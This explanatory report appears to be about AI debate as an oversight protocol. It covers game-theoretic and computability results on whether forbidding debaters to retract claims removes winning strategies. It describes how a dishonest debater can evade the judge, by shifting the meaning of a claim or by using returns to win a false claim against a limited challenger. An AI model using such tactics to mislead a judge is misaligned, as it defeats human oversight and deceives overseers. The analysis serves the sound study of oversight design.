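# Debate as an oversight protocol: does forbidding debaters to retract claims remove winning strategies?

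## What is a debate protocol, and why is the honest side supposed to win?

In AI safety research, debate is a method for supervising AI systems on work that people cannot check on their own. Two AI systems argue about a question, and a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, decides who won. A debate protocol sets the rules for who speaks when, which moves a debater may make, and how the judge reaches a verdict. Researchers hope that under the right protocol, the debater arguing for the truth can always win. If so, systems trained to win debates will learn to tell the truth, even on questions the judge could not answer alone.

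Debate is meant to address a weakness in the usual way of training AI systems. People reward the outputs they like, which works as long as they can tell good work from bad. *Writeup*, a report by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues on OpenAI's debate research in late 2019, compares this to hiring a physicist and paying for answers by how good they look to a layperson. The physicist then has little reason to be right. Debate is like hiring a second physicist, who earns the fee by exposing the first one's mistakes.

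Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate in *AI safety via debate*, and its aim has changed little since. Li (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, describes debate as a way to break complex questions into simpler claims that a judge can easily settle directly. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) describes the benefit as extending reliable oversight to computations that the judge could not feasibly perform.

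### The debate game

The simplest version in Irving and colleagues has five steps:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and picks a winner.
5. One debater's win is the other's loss (game theorists call this a zero-sum game), and each debater maximises its own probability of winning.

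The judge needs some instruction for step 4, and the paper suggests "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." Nobody assigns a debater the false side, so both can give the same true answer. After training, the system can stop at step 2, because the debate is there to shape the answers during training and a user needs only the answers.

The paper's running example is a debate about where to go on vacation. The first debater says Alaska and the second says Bali, which sounds warmer. The first debater objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The second replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one debater no longer believes another statement could change the judge's mind, and resigns.

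All the points and counterpoints relevant to the choice, such as Bali's beaches or Alaska's summers, form a tree far too large to show the judge, so the judge sees only the single path that the debate follows. If both debaters are strong and each picks the best point available, the result on that path is evidence about the whole tree. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go. An amateur cannot tell which opening move is best, but can count the score once two experts have finished the game.

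All of this depends on what the paper calls its central claim, that keeping up a lie is harder for a debater than exposing it is for the opponent. The claim may hold in some settings and not in others, and with human judges we can find out only by experiment. But if a fixed procedure replaces the human judge, we can say exactly when the honest debater wins.

### Winning strategies

A strategy is a rule that specifies a player's move in every position where it is their turn. A winning strategy is one that guarantees the player a win whatever the opponent does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Games* explains that two opponents cannot both have one, because if they played these strategies against each other, both would have to win.

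It is less obvious that one of them must have a winning strategy. In a finite game with open moves and a fixed verdict rule, one of them always does. To see why, draw the game as a tree and label it from the end:

- Start with the endings. The verdict rule says who wins each of them, so write that player's name there.
- Go to the positions one move before the end. If the player to move can reach an ending with their own name on it, write their name on the position. If they can't, every move hands the win to the opponent, so write the opponent's name.
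- Do the same for the positions one move earlier, and keep going.

The game has finite length, so the labels eventually reach the opening position, which gets exactly one player's name. That player can win by always moving to a position labelled with their name. They always have such a move on their turn, and every move the opponent can make leads to another position with that label. The result goes back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo in 1913, and *What Logic Games are Trying to Tell Us* (van Benthem, 2002) describes the procedure as colouring the tree.

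Both conditions on the game matter. If the judge might decide the same transcript differently on different days, the endings have no definite labels and the procedure can't start. The procedure also fails if moves are hidden. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one player secretly picks 0 or 1, the other then picks 0 or 1, and the second player wins if the numbers match. Neither player has a winning strategy, because whatever number either one picks, the opponent's number might beat it.

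The labelling argument shows that one of the debaters can force a win, but not that it is the honest one. If a judge always rules for whoever spoke last, for example, the verdict rule is fixed and the last speaker has a winning strategy, whether or not they are honest. For debate to be useful, its rules have to make winning depend on the truth.

### The evaluation game

Logicians have a game where the tie is exact. It is usually credited to the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka, who built on a suggestion by Leon Henkin in the late 1950s. Two players argue over a sentence about some agreed collection of objects. The defender upholds the sentence, and the challenger attacks it. The logical words in the sentence determine who moves:

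- At "some", the defender picks an object, and play continues with the claim about that object.
- At "or", the defender picks one of the two parts, and play continues with that part.
- At "every", the challenger picks the object.
- At "and", the challenger picks the part.
- At "not", the players swap roles and play continues with the rest of the sentence.
- When no logical words remain, there is only a simple statement such as "0 differs from 1". The judge checks it. The defender wins if it is true and the challenger wins if it is false.

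Each step removes one logical word, so the game always ends. The defender provably has a winning strategy exactly when the sentence is true, and otherwise the challenger has one.

The proof is by induction on the number of logical words in a sentence. If there are none, the judge's check decides the debate, so the theorem holds. Now suppose the theorem holds for all sentences with fewer logical words than the one being debated.

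Suppose the sentence is "A or B". If it is true, at least one part is true, so the defender picks a true part and, by assumption, has a winning strategy from there. If it is false, both parts are false, and the challenger has a winning strategy whichever part the defender picks. "Some" works the same way, except that the defender chooses among all the objects instead of between two parts.

If the sentence is "A and B" and it is true, both parts are true, so the defender can win whichever one the challenger picks. If it is false, the challenger picks a false part and wins from there. "Every" is the same again with more options. Finally, "not A" is true when A is false. In that case the challenger has a winning strategy in the game for A, and the swap of roles hands that strategy to the defender. If "not A" is false, the swap hands the defender's strategy for A to the challenger. This covers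 all the cases. (There is one piece of small print. If the collection of objects is infinite, combining the defender's replies to all possible challenges into a single strategy takes the axiom of choice.)

The proof also shows how to play. *A 4-hours Course in Recursive Game Theory for Classical Arithmetic* (Berardi, 2014) gives the defender's best strategy as choosing "some true instance", if there is one. The challenger should choose a false one. A defender of a true sentence can therefore win by saying only true things, which is the property debate is meant to have.

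The vacation question has this form. The claim in dispute is that some destination is at least as good as every other. The defender names a destination, the challenger names a rival, and the judge compares the two. A judge who can rank any two destinations can therefore find the best one in a two-move debate, without evaluating them all.

### Two examples with one bit each

Let $x$ and $y$ each be 0 or 1, and take the sentence "for every $x$ some $y$ differs from $x$". The challenger picks $x$ first, because "every" comes first. If the challenger picks 0, the defender picks 1, and the judge checks that they differ. If the challenger picks 1, the defender picks 0. The defender has four strategies (two replies to 0, combined with two replies to 1), and the sentence is true because the strategy of always answering with the opposite bit wins every play.

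For the sentence "some $y$ differs from every $x$", the defender has to go first instead. If the defender picks 0, the challenger also picks 0, and "0 differs from 0" is false. Copying works the same way if the defender picks 1, so the challenger has a winning strategy and the sentence is false.

The two sentences end in the same check, and all that differs is who has to commit first. Lecture notes on East Carolina University's *PSPACE-Complete Problems* page write the same pair as formulas over true and false,

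$$\forall x\,\exists y\;\big((x\lor y)\land(\lnot x\lor\lnot y)\big)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\exists y\,\forall x\;\big((x\lor y)\land(\lnot x\lor\lnot y)\big),$$

where the part in brackets holds when exactly one of $x$ and $y$ is true. Formulas of this kind, with a string of "some" and "every" in front of a condition on bits, are what connects the evaluation game to the power of debate.

### What a fast judge can decide

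Complexity theory sorts questions by the resources needed to answer them. To apply it to debate, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a fast algorithm $H$, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the length of the question $q$. The debaters have unlimited computing power.

With no AI involved, $H$ answers the question by itself, and the questions it can handle make up the class P. If a single AI supplies an answer $x$ and $H$ only checks it, the question becomes $\exists x\,H(q,x)$, and the class is NP. A "yes" to one of these questions has evidence that is quick to check, though perhaps very hard to find. Adding an opponent who replies with $y$ gives $\exists x\,\forall y\,H(q,x,y)$. The first debater wins if there is an $x$ that $H$ accepts whatever $y$ the opponent gives. Each further statement adds another "some" ($\exists$) or "every" ($\forall$)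 before $H$. If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the class is PSPACE, which contains every question a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes NP, and complexity theorists expect it to be far larger.

This is the evaluation game again. One debater chooses at each "some", the other chooses at each "every", and $H$ checks what is left. For the bit version, lecture notes from Boston University state the truth theorem that a formula is true exactly when the player who chooses at "some" has a winning strategy. They add that deciding whether such a formula is true is PSPACE-complete, meaning that the problem is in PSPACE and every other problem in PSPACE translates into it.

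Memory is the right measure partly because a program with little memory can work out who wins. Krötzsch (2024) gives the procedure in *Complexity Theory*. The program sets the first variable to true and evaluates the rest of the formula, then sets it to false and evaluates the rest again in the same memory. It combines the two results with OR if the variable's quantifier is "some" and with AND if it is "every". A formula with 100 variables has $2^{100}$ possible endings, but the program stores only the path it is on, which is 100 values long.

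Debate can check any computation that uses little memory, even one that runs for exponential time. Lecture notes from the University of Washington describe a method that repeatedly cuts the computation in half. The defender states the contents of the machine's memory at the midpoint, and the challenger chooses which half to dispute. They then repeat this on the disputed half. If the computation has $2^{100}$ steps, 100 rounds narrow the dispute to a single step, which a fast judge can check.

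Irving and colleagues use the same idea to count primes. Suppose the defender claims a total for a very large range. The defender must also give totals for the lower and upper halves, and the judge checks that they add up. If the overall total is wrong, at least one of the halves must be wrong too. The challenger picks out a wrong half, and they repeat the process on it until one number is left, which the judge tests. For example, there are six primes below 14: 2, 3 and 5 in the lower half, and 7, 11 and 13 in the upper half. A defender who claims seven has to overstate one of the halves, then one of the quarters, and ends up calling a number prime when it isn't, which the judge can catch with a few additions and one primality test.

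The judge has to read very little of the debate, according to *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026). In one of the paper's protocols, the computation is a circuit, a network of simple gates that each combine two bits into one. The defender writes down the output of every gate, and the challenger points to one gate where the output doesn't follow from the inputs. The judge reads the challenger's pointer and three of the defender's bits. For a circuit with $s$ gates, that is at most $\log_2 s+3$ bits, or about 23 bits for a million gates. More generally, the paper proves that a judge who reads a number of bits proportional to $\log n$, where $n$ is the length of the input, can decide every problem in PSPACE/poly, a slight extension of PSPACE that allows a fixed hint for each input length.

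This protocol depends heavily on the defender not changing its bits after writing them. If the defender could rewrite the inputs of the disputed gate after seeing where the challenger pointed, it could make almost any gate look right, and the judge would learn almost nothing from checking one gate.

These theorems assume optimal play and a judge who applies the verdict rule without error. Irving and colleagues call the link to complexity classes an analogy and do not expect trainable systems to reach all of PSPACE. OpenAI's announcement of the paper, *AI safety via debate* (2018), adds that training is not guaranteed to reach optimal play and that people may be poor judges of even the simplest disputed facts. The results are best read as showing that the judge's own speed need not be the limiting factor.

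### Why a winning debater never needs to go back

In the original proposal, a debate follows a single line of argument, and debaters who switch arguments "admit defeat and lose". In the vacation example, if the first debater proposes Alaska, hears "Bali" and answers "Wait, no...Hawaii!", the second debater should win, because Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska. This is a no-return rule, under which each choice in the debate is final. Irving and colleagues admit that the rule is unnatural for people, who learn from each other as they argue. They defend it by saying that they care about the end of training, when both debaters already use the best arguments available.

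Given that assumption, the rule does not hurt the winning side. A debater with a winning strategy has a move at every turn that preserves the win however the opponent replies, so the debater never has a reason to take it back. If Hawaii is the best destination, a debater able to work this out would have opened with Hawaii.

Permission to go back doesn't give the losing side a winning strategy either. Bonnay (2004), in *Preuves et jeux sémantiques*, studied evaluation games in which the defender may return to an earlier choice. Soloviev (2022), in *The Verifier-Falsifier Games with Restrictions on Computational Complexity of Strategies*, reports Bonnay's theorem that the same side has a winning strategy with or without this permission, provided that there is no limit on what the players can compute. If the sentence is true, the defender can win with the original strategy and never go back.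 If it is false, the challenger has a winning reply to each new attempt, and a play that never ends counts as a loss for the defender. In the second one-bit example, the defender can switch from 0 to 1, but the challenger then switches to 1 as well.

The proviso is a big one, because a right choice can exist without the debater having any way to find it.

### Return, shift of meaning and concession

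Debaters can take back what they said in several ways, and "going back" has so far meant only one of them. This report uses *retraction* for any withdrawal or replacement of an earlier statement. The effects on the honest side depend a great deal on the kind of retraction.

A *return*, which logicians call backtracking, means going back to an earlier choice after seeing the reply and choosing differently. "Wait, no...Hawaii!" is an example. The debater openly abandons the earlier claim for another one, without changing what the earlier claim meant. *Two Remarks about Game Semantics of Classical Logic* (Coquand, 2026) describes a game in which only the defender may do this, with the intuition that the defender learns from the challenger's replies.

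In a *shift of meaning*, a debater keeps the words of a claim but changes what they mean. Barnes and colleagues saw this in debates between people, where the dishonest debater would claim to have meant whatever best suited the part of the argument under attack. In the prime count example, suppose the defender claims there are seven primes below 14 because there are four between 0 and 7 and three between 7 and 14. If the challenger disputes either count, the defender says that "between" includes the endpoints, which makes both counts correct because 7 is in each range. If the challenger disputes the addition instead, the defender says that the ranges don't overlap. Each answer works by itself, and because the debate follows only one path, the judge hears only one of them and never sees that they conflict. A no-return rule doesn't prevent this, because the wording of the claim stays the same.

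A debater makes a *concession* by accepting an opponent's objection or claim, which then counts as settled. Under the rules Barnes and colleagues arrived at, a debater who faces an objection must concede or challenge it. If the debater concedes, the objection becomes part of their argument. If they challenge it, it can become the subject of the next round. Conceding is a retraction because the original claim no longer stands as first stated. If the first debater in the vacation example concedes the point about expedited service, the passport no longer rules out Bali, and any further case for Alaska must rest on other reasons.

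## What changes when a debater may go back on an earlier choice?

Going back on an earlier choice can help a debater who cannot work out in advance which choice is right. It is hard to prove how much this helps people or trained models, because nobody can say exactly what they can work out. Logicians get exact results by asking what a program can do. They call a strategy computable if some program can carry it out, however long it takes. Some true sentences have a winning strategy but no computable one, so if debaters may not go back, no program can be sure of winning when it defends these sentences.

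### A true sentence that no program can defend

The standard example is "every program either halts after some number of steps or never halts". Guillermo and Miquey (2016), in *Classical realizability and arithmetical formulæ*, treat it as a game that runs roughly like this:

1. The challenger names a program.
2. The defender says either "halts within $n$ steps", for some number $n$, or "never halts".
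3. If the defender said "never halts", the challenger names a number of steps $p$.
4. The judge runs the program for $n$ or $p$ steps and checks the defender's claim against the result.

The sentence is true, so a defender with unlimited powers wins by giving whichever reply is true. If some program could play a winning strategy under the no-return rule, we could use it to find out whether any given program halts. We would enter the given program as the challenger's opening move and read the reply. If the reply is "halts within $n$ steps", then the program does halt, because otherwise the strategy would lose at the judge's check. If the reply is "never halts", then no $p$ can refute it, because the strategy beats every challenge, so the program runs forever.

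No computable winning strategy exists, because one would solve the halting problem, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do that. Given any supposed solver, one can write a program that runs the solver on its own code and then does the opposite of what the solver predicts.

The obstacle is that one strategy must handle all programs. For any single program, some trivial program prints the correct reply, but nobody has a general method for telling which trivial program to use.

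If the defender may return to an earlier choice, it can win easily. It starts by saying "never halts", whatever the program. The challenger names $p$, and the defender runs the program for $p$ steps. If the program is still running, the defender has won. If it has halted, the defender returns to step 2 and says "halts within $p$ steps", which it now knows is true. For example, if the program halts after 1,000 steps and the challenger names 5,000, the defender switches to "halts within 5,000 steps" and wins. The defender never has to search for such a number itself, because the challenger can refute "never halts" only by naming one.

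Berardi gives the same argument in a more general form, using any table of yes and no entries with infinitely long rows for which no program can decide whether a given row contains a yes. The defender claims that every row $x$ has a column $y$ such that, for every column $z$, either entry $(x,y)$ is yes or entry $(x,z)$ is no. The defender first chooses column 0. If that choice fails, the challenger must have pointed to a yes, so the defender goes back and chooses that column instead.

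This is an awkward way for an honest debater to win because the defender, though on the correct side, guesses "never halts", which is false for many programs. A rule that made every false claim an immediate loss would therefore remove the strategy, just as a no-return rule does.

### Coquand's game

In *A semantics of evidence for classical arithmetic* (1991), the logician Thierry Coquand extended this permission to every sentence of arithmetic. The idea came from Gerhard Gentzen's first proof that arithmetic is consistent. Gentzen never published that proof, which can be read as an analysis of truth in terms of games.

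For simplicity, write the sentence in the form "some $x_1$, for every $y_1$, some $x_2$, for every $y_2$, and so on, satisfies $C$", where the variables stand for natural numbers and $C$ is a condition that a program can check. Every arithmetical sentence has an equivalent in this form. In Guillermo and Miquey's version of the rules, the players keep a list of positions from which the defender may move. At the start, the list contains only the original sentence. Each round then goes as follows:

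- The defender picks any position on the list and chooses a number for the next "some".
- The challenger replies with a number for the "every" that follows.
- If variables remain, the new position joins the list, and the old ones stay on it.
- If no variables remain, the judge checks $C$. The defender wins if it is true. If it is false, the attempt has failed and the defender moves again.

If this goes on forever, the challenger wins.

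In the evaluation game, a false statement at the end loses the debate, but here the defender loses only that attempt. Coquand (1993), in *A semantics of evidence for classical arithmetic*, a revised version of the 1991 note, calls the game "rather unfair" to the challenger, who must always answer the latest move, while the defender can even return to a position it had abandoned.

The imbalance exists because we are asking what a defender limited to computable strategies can do, while putting no limit on how the challenger finds its moves. Berardi presents returns as compensation for this. The rule about endless play stops the defender from using returns merely to put off defeat.

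### The minimum example

The halting strategy needs at most one return, but the strategy in Coquand's best-known example can need many. Let $f$ be a function that assigns a natural number to each of $0, 1, 2, \dots$. The example is the sentence "some $x$ has $f(x)\le f(y)$ for every $y$", which means that $f$ has a smallest value. This is true because natural numbers cannot keep decreasing forever. Both debaters can look up values of $f$ one at a time, but they know nothing else about it.

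No program can choose the right $x$ in advance for every $f$. Given the function that equals 1 everywhere, any candidate program looks up finitely many values and then outputs some $x$. If $f$ is changed to 0 at one place that the program did not look up and that is different from $x$, the program reads the same values and outputs the same $x$. The challenger then wins by pointing to the 0.

With returns, the defender can start at $x=0$. Each time the challenger names a place with a smaller value, the defender returns and chooses that place. Coquand runs this strategy on a function that begins 10, 8, 3, 27, against an opponent that always names the next place along:

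| Defender chooses | Challenger names | Judge checks |
|---|---|---|
| $x=0$ | $y=1$ | $10\le 8$ is false |
| $x=1$ | $y=2$ | $8\le 3$ is false |
| $x=2$ | $y=3$ | $3\le 27$ is true |

The defender wins after two returns. Each return lowers the value by at least 1, so a defender who starts at a value of 10 can return at most ten times against any challenger. In general, the limit is $f(0)$. No single limit holds for all functions, because $f(0)$ can be arbitrarily large.

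The defender may not have found the minimum. If $f(4)=0$, the challenger could have refuted $x=2$ but did not. The sentence is still true, but the defender's example for it is wrong. Berardi points out that this cannot happen with sentences of the form "for every $x$ some $y$ satisfies $C$", because the judge checks the defender's choice directly. It can happen when the challenger still has a move after that choice.

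A wrong example can still lead to a correct answer. In Coquand's run, the opponent looks for a $u$ where $f(u)\le f(u+1)$. It asks for the minimum, tests whether the next value is smaller, and objects if it is. After two objections it finds $u=2$, which is correct whether or not 3 is the smallest value of $f$.

### When returns change who can win

As in Bonnay's theorem, going back on earlier choices does not change who has a winning strategy in Coquand's game if there is no limit on what the debaters can compute. The only part that needs proof is that the challenger can always answer the defender of a false sentence.

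The challenger does this by keeping every position on the list false. At the start, the list contains only the original sentence, which is false. Any position the defender picks has the form "there is an $x$ such that, for every $y$, ...". Since that position is false, whatever $x$ the defender chooses, the challenger can reply with a $y$ that is a counterexample, which makes the new position false too. When the variables run out, the judge finds $C$ false, whichever positions the defender went back to.

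The proof relies on a challenger who can always find the counterexample. (If it cannot, the defender of a false sentence may get away with it.)

Returns do make a difference once we require the defender's strategy to be computable. Peano arithmetic is the usual set of axioms for the natural numbers, with addition, multiplication and proof by induction. Aschieri (2011), in *Interactive Learning Based Realizability and 1-Backtracking Games*, describes Coquand's result that every theorem of Peano arithmetic has a computable winning strategy in the game with returns, and that the strategy comes from the theorem's proof. This fails without returns, because the halting sentence is a theorem but has no computable winning strategy in that game.

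The hard part of turning a proof into a strategy is handling lemmas. A mathematician proves $A$, proves that $A$ implies $B$, and concludes $B$. To get a strategy for $B$, we let the strategy for $A$ play against the strategy for "$A$ implies $B$". In the run in the table, for example, $A$ is "$f$ has a smallest value" and $B$ is "some $u$ has $f(u)\le f(u+1)$". The strategy for $A$ proposes minimums, the other one tests them, and the exchange ends with a value for $u$.

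In general, both sides of such an exchange may go back on an earlier choice, so it is not obvious that the exchange ever finishes. Each strategy wins against opponents who never go back, but now each faces an opponent who does. Under Coquand's rule, when one side goes back on a choice, the other ignores the moves made since that choice and continues as if its opponent had never gone back. Coquand proved that two winning strategies always finish their exchange under this rule.

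### A search that wins every true sentence

Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that some true sentences of arithmetic have no proof in Peano arithmetic. A computable defender who may return to earlier choices without limit can win these as well. Guillermo and Miquey prove this with a single systematic search that works for every true sentence.

Take a sentence of the form "some $x_1$, for every $y_1$, some $x_2$, for every $y_2$, satisfies $C$". The defender goes through all pairs $(x_1,x_2)$ in an order that reaches each one eventually:

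$$(0,0),\ (0,1),\ (1,0),\ (0,2),\ (1,1),\ (2,0),\ \dots$$

To try $(0,0)$, the defender chooses $x_1=0$ and gets a reply, say $y_1=7$. It then chooses $x_2=0$, gets a reply for $y_2$, and the judge checks $C$. If $C$ is false, the defender tries $(0,1)$ by returning to the position after the 7 and choosing $x_2=1$. If it chose $x_1=0$ afresh, the challenger might change the 7. For $(1,0)$ the defender needs a new opening, but for $(0,2)$ it returns to the position after the 7 again. The challenger therefore replies only once to each $x_1$ and once to each pair.

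If the search goes on forever, the defender has tried every pair, and $C$ was false each time. The challenger's replies, one $y_1$ for each $x_1$ and one $y_2$ for each pair, then form a winning strategy in the game without returns, so the sentence is false. Therefore, if the sentence is true, the search must stop, and it can stop only when the defender wins. The same argument works for any number of variables.

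Together with the proof about false sentences, this shows that the defender in Coquand's game has a computable winning strategy exactly when the sentence is true. Berardi also states this result.

This result is of limited use, because the search makes the same kind of moves for true and false sentences, and the defender does not know which it is defending. Guillermo and Miquey write that a blind enumeration of this kind "has no interesting computational content". There is also no general way to calculate how long the search might take. Consider the sentence "this program halts after some number of steps". If we could compute a limit on the number of attempts needed when it is true, we could run the search up to that limit and see whether the program halts, which would again solve the halting problem. So a judge who has watched the search fail a million times has no general way of knowing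 whether to stop it.

The defender also has to find out, after each attempt, whether it has won. This is no problem when a program can check $C$, but Guillermo and Miquey discuss a case where none can, because the final statement is about whether a program halts. If the judge somehow knows the answer and announces it, the defender can say "halts" and, if that fails, switch to "never halts". If the defender has to recognise the win unaided, no program can carry out a winning strategy. In a real debate, relying on the judge this way would amount to asking the judge the original question.

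A strategy taken from a proof can be much faster than the search. Aschieri makes this comparison for the minimum example, where the search tries every number in turn until it reaches the true minimum. Suppose that $f(0)=10$, that $f$ is 0 only at place 1,000,000, and that the challenger always names that place. The search starts at 0 and wins after a million returns. The strategy in the table jumps to the challenger's counterexample and wins after one. The theorem about computable strategies applies to both, but a debater with a limited budget can use only the faster one.

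### Returning without reopening

The search depends on the defender resuming positions it had left. In the halting and minimum examples, the defender never resumes a choice it has abandoned, because it no longer needs it. Coquand singled out this behaviour in 1991 and called it "simple backtracking". Logicians now call it 1-backtracking. In the version of the game that enforces it, going back to an earlier position permanently deletes everything that came after that position.

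Coquand also noticed a resemblance to learning theory, which Berardi explains using E. Mark Gold's idea of learning in the limit. In Gold's idea, a learner makes a series of guesses and may change its mind any finite number of times. Only the last guess has to be right, and the learner need not know that it is the last.

Aschieri gives a general recipe for strategies of this kind. The program keeps a record of facts, which is empty at the start, and plays as follows:

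1. When a choice depends on whether some number has a certain checkable property, the program looks in its record. If it finds no such number there, it assumes that none exists.
2. If the debate ends in a false statement, the challenger's moves contain a counterexample to one of these assumptions. The program adds it to the record.
3. The program returns to the earliest choice that the new fact would change, and plays on from there.

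In the halting example, the program assumes that no halting time exists, and the challenger's $p$ is the first entry in the record. The record only grows, and the choices based on it eventually stop changing, at which point the defender wins. Aschieri (2011) proves in the doctoral thesis *Learning, Realizability and Games in Classical Arithmetic* that programs built on this principle match the computable winning strategies of the single-level game one to one.

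*Games with 1-backtracking* (Berardi, Coquand and Hayashi, 2010) shows that a player has a computable winning strategy with single-level returns exactly when the player has a winning strategy without returns that is computable with a halting oracle. A halting oracle is an imaginary device that correctly answers any question about whether a program halts.

If the defender can win with a strategy that consults the oracle, a program without an oracle can also win by retracting choices. It imitates the strategy, but replaces each oracle query by running the program being queried for, say, 100 steps and assuming that it never halts if it is still running. If the imitation ends up with a false statement, at least one of these answers was wrong. It then runs the queried programs for longer until one of its choices changes, and returns to the earliest choice that changed. Each answer can change only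 once, from "never halts" to "halts", so the first choice settles after finitely many changes, then the second, and so on until the defender wins.

### Going back on a return

Coquand suspected in 1991 that single-level returns would not be enough for every true sentence, but had no concrete counterexample. The 1993 version contains a sentence that works as one: "$f$ is either bounded or unbounded". The defender can win like this:

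1. It says that $f$ is unbounded. The challenger must name a number for $f$ to exceed, say 50.
2. The defender returns and says that $f$ is bounded, with 50 as the bound. The challenger must name a place where $f$ is greater than 50. If it fails, the defender wins.
3. Suppose it names place 9, where $f(9)=80$. The defender goes back to the claim it abandoned in step 1, where the challenger's 50 is still waiting for an answer, and replies with place 9. Since 80 is greater than 50, the defender wins.

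In step 3 the defender undoes its own return. If returns deleted the abandoned moves, the 50 would be gone. The defender could say "unbounded" again, but the challenger could then name a new number, such as 80, and place 9 would no longer be an answer. If the function really is unbounded, this could go on forever.

No other single-level strategy works for all computable functions. By the result of Berardi and colleagues, such a strategy would let a program with a halting oracle decide whether a function is bounded, which is impossible by a standard theorem of computability theory.

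The strategy needs only two returns, whereas the minimum strategy can need any number and still obey the single-level rule. Limiting how often debaters may go back is therefore a different restriction from forbidding them to reopen abandoned lines.

Aschieri (2015), in *Game Semantics and the Geometry of Backtracking*, compares the levels to courts. Two ordinary judges cannot overturn each other's decisions, but an appeal court can overturn both. Likewise, a debater using a level-2 strategy may take back a level-1 retraction, one using a level-3 strategy may take back a level-2 retraction, and so on. According to Berardi, level 2 corresponds to the reasoning required for elementary analysis, and level 3 to that required for Ramsey's theorem, a basic result in combinatorics. Level 1 already covers most theorems of a first course in algebra.

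Higher levels can make debates much longer. Aschieri bounded the length of exchanges in which both sides may return to earlier choices, in terms of the sizes and levels of the two strategies. Only the lower level affects how many exponentials the bound contains. If one side uses level 1 and the other level 5, the bound is a single exponential. If the lower level is 2, it is an exponential of an exponential, and each further level adds one more. A debater who never reopens abandoned lines therefore keeps the bound down whatever the opponent does, although even a single exponential soon allows debates too long for any judge to hear.

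### From computable to affordable

Real debates are about finite questions, which a program could in principle always answer, so the limit is how much computation a debater can do. The minimum example carries over if we replace the infinite function with a list of $N$ different numbers and count how many entries each debater reads. The defender claims that some entry is the smallest and has to point to it, and the challenger replies by pointing to another. As before, the defender wins if its entry is no larger than the challenger's.

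Under the no-return rule, a defender must read all $N$ entries to be certain of winning, because any unread entry could be smaller than the one it picks. Suppose $N$ is 1,000,000, the numbers are in random order, and the defender can read only 1,000 of them. It points to the smallest it has seen. If the challenger can read the whole list, the defender wins only when the true minimum is among those 1,000 entries, a 0.1% chance. If the challenger reads 1,000 other entries, the smallest of the 2,000 is equally likely to be in either batch, so the defender wins half the time.

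If the defender may return to its earlier choice without limit, it wins every time, even against the challenger who has read the whole list. Each time the challenger points to a smaller entry, the defender adopts it. The challenger can only prolong the debate, which it does by always pointing to the next smaller number. If the defender starts with the smallest of 1,000 randomly chosen entries, about 1,000 others are smaller on average, so it would need about that many returns. It reads no further entries itself, because the judge's comparison already shows that the challenger's entry is smaller.

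A cap on the number of returns removes most of this advantage. With ten returns, the defender beats the challenger who has read everything only if at most ten entries are smaller than its opening choice. The probability of that is about 1.1%, which is eleven times higher than with no returns but far from certainty.

Unlimited returns reduce the defender's work but add to the judge's, and debate is usually meant to save the judge's time. The judge compares two numbers only once when returns are forbidden, but once per attempt when they are unlimited, or about 1,000 times in the drawn-out case.

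A win is stronger evidence that the defender has found the minimum when the challenger has read more of the list. A challenger who has read the whole list can keep objecting until the defender is left with the true minimum. If each debater has read only 1,000 entries, the defender ends up with the smallest entry either of them has read, which has at most a 0.2% chance of being the smallest on the list.

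## Can permission to go back let a false claim win?

The defender of a false claim cannot beat a challenger who always finds the right counterexample. But if the challenger is limited, permission to go back can give the defender a strategy that wins every time. Coquand's 2026 note discusses two examples, one from Soloviev and one from Berardi.

### A false bound

Soloviev's example uses the Ackermann function $A$, which grows extremely fast. In one common version, its values at 0, 1, 2 and 3 are 1, 3, 7 and 61, and the number of digits in $A(4)$ is far too long to write out. The defender claims that "some $x$ has $y\le A(x)$ for every $y$", which would make $A(x)$ at least as large as every natural number. This is false, because the challenger can always reply with $y=A(x)+1$.

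Now suppose the challenger can use only primitive recursive strategies. A primitive recursive program can loop, but it must fix the number of repetitions before each loop starts. Most everyday calculations can be written this way, but the Ackermann function $A$ cannot, because it eventually outgrows every primitive recursive function. The challenger therefore has no general way to compute $A(x)+1$.

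If debaters can't go back, neither side has a winning strategy. No primitive recursive rule for choosing $y$ always wins, because every such rule gives a number no larger than $A(x)$ for some $x$. But a defender who settles on one $x$ loses to a challenger that has the number $A(x)+1$ hard-coded as its choice of $y$.

With returns, the defender can win by trying 0, 1, 2 and so on. Here is the debate against a challenger who replies to $x$ with $10^{x+2}$:

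| Defender chooses | Challenger names | Judge checks |
|---|---|---|
| $x=0$ | $y=100$ | $100\le 1$ is false |
| $x=1$ | $y=1{,}000$ | $1{,}000\le 3$ is false |
| $x=2$ | $y=10{,}000$ | $10{,}000\le 7$ is false |
| $x=3$ | $y=100{,}000$ | $100{,}000\le 61$ is false |
| $x=4$ | $y=1{,}000{,}000$ | $1{,}000{,}000\le A(4)$ is true |

With a faster-growing rule, the challenger would last longer but eventually lose. The challenger also loses if the rule takes the earlier attempts into account, because the defender's choices are always 0, 1, 2 and so on, so the challenger's successive replies still form a primitive recursive sequence.

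Soloviev also proves that, in general, the defender can win without knowing the challenger's strategy if it can list every strategy the challenger might be using and compute a way to beat each one. The defender assumes that the challenger is using the first strategy on the list and plays to beat it. If the challenger makes a move that doesn't fit that strategy, the defender returns to the start of the game and assumes the second, and so on. It wins when it reaches the right strategy, if not before.

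Going back helps the honest side with the opposite claim, "for every $x$ some $y$ is greater than $A(x)$". This claim is true, but Soloviev points out that a defender limited to primitive recursive strategies cannot be sure of winning. If that defender may go back, it can name 1, 2, 3 and so on until it passes $A(x)$, although for $x=4$ no real debate could last long enough.

### A false claim about functions

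In Berardi's example, which Coquand reports from unpublished remarks, the challenger's limit is on information. The defender names a whole function $f$ and claims:

$$\text{some } f \text{ has, for every } x, \text{ some } y \text{ with } f(x)=0 \text{ and } f(y)\ne 0.$$

Such a function would have to be 0 everywhere and also different from 0 somewhere, so the claim is false.

The challenger may look up as many values of $f$ as it likes, but only finitely many, before it names $x$. It must also have a reply to every possible function. (Logicians call a strategy like this continuous.) The defender beats every such challenger as follows:

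1. It names the function that is 1 everywhere. This attempt fails, because $f(x)=1$ whatever $x$ the challenger names.
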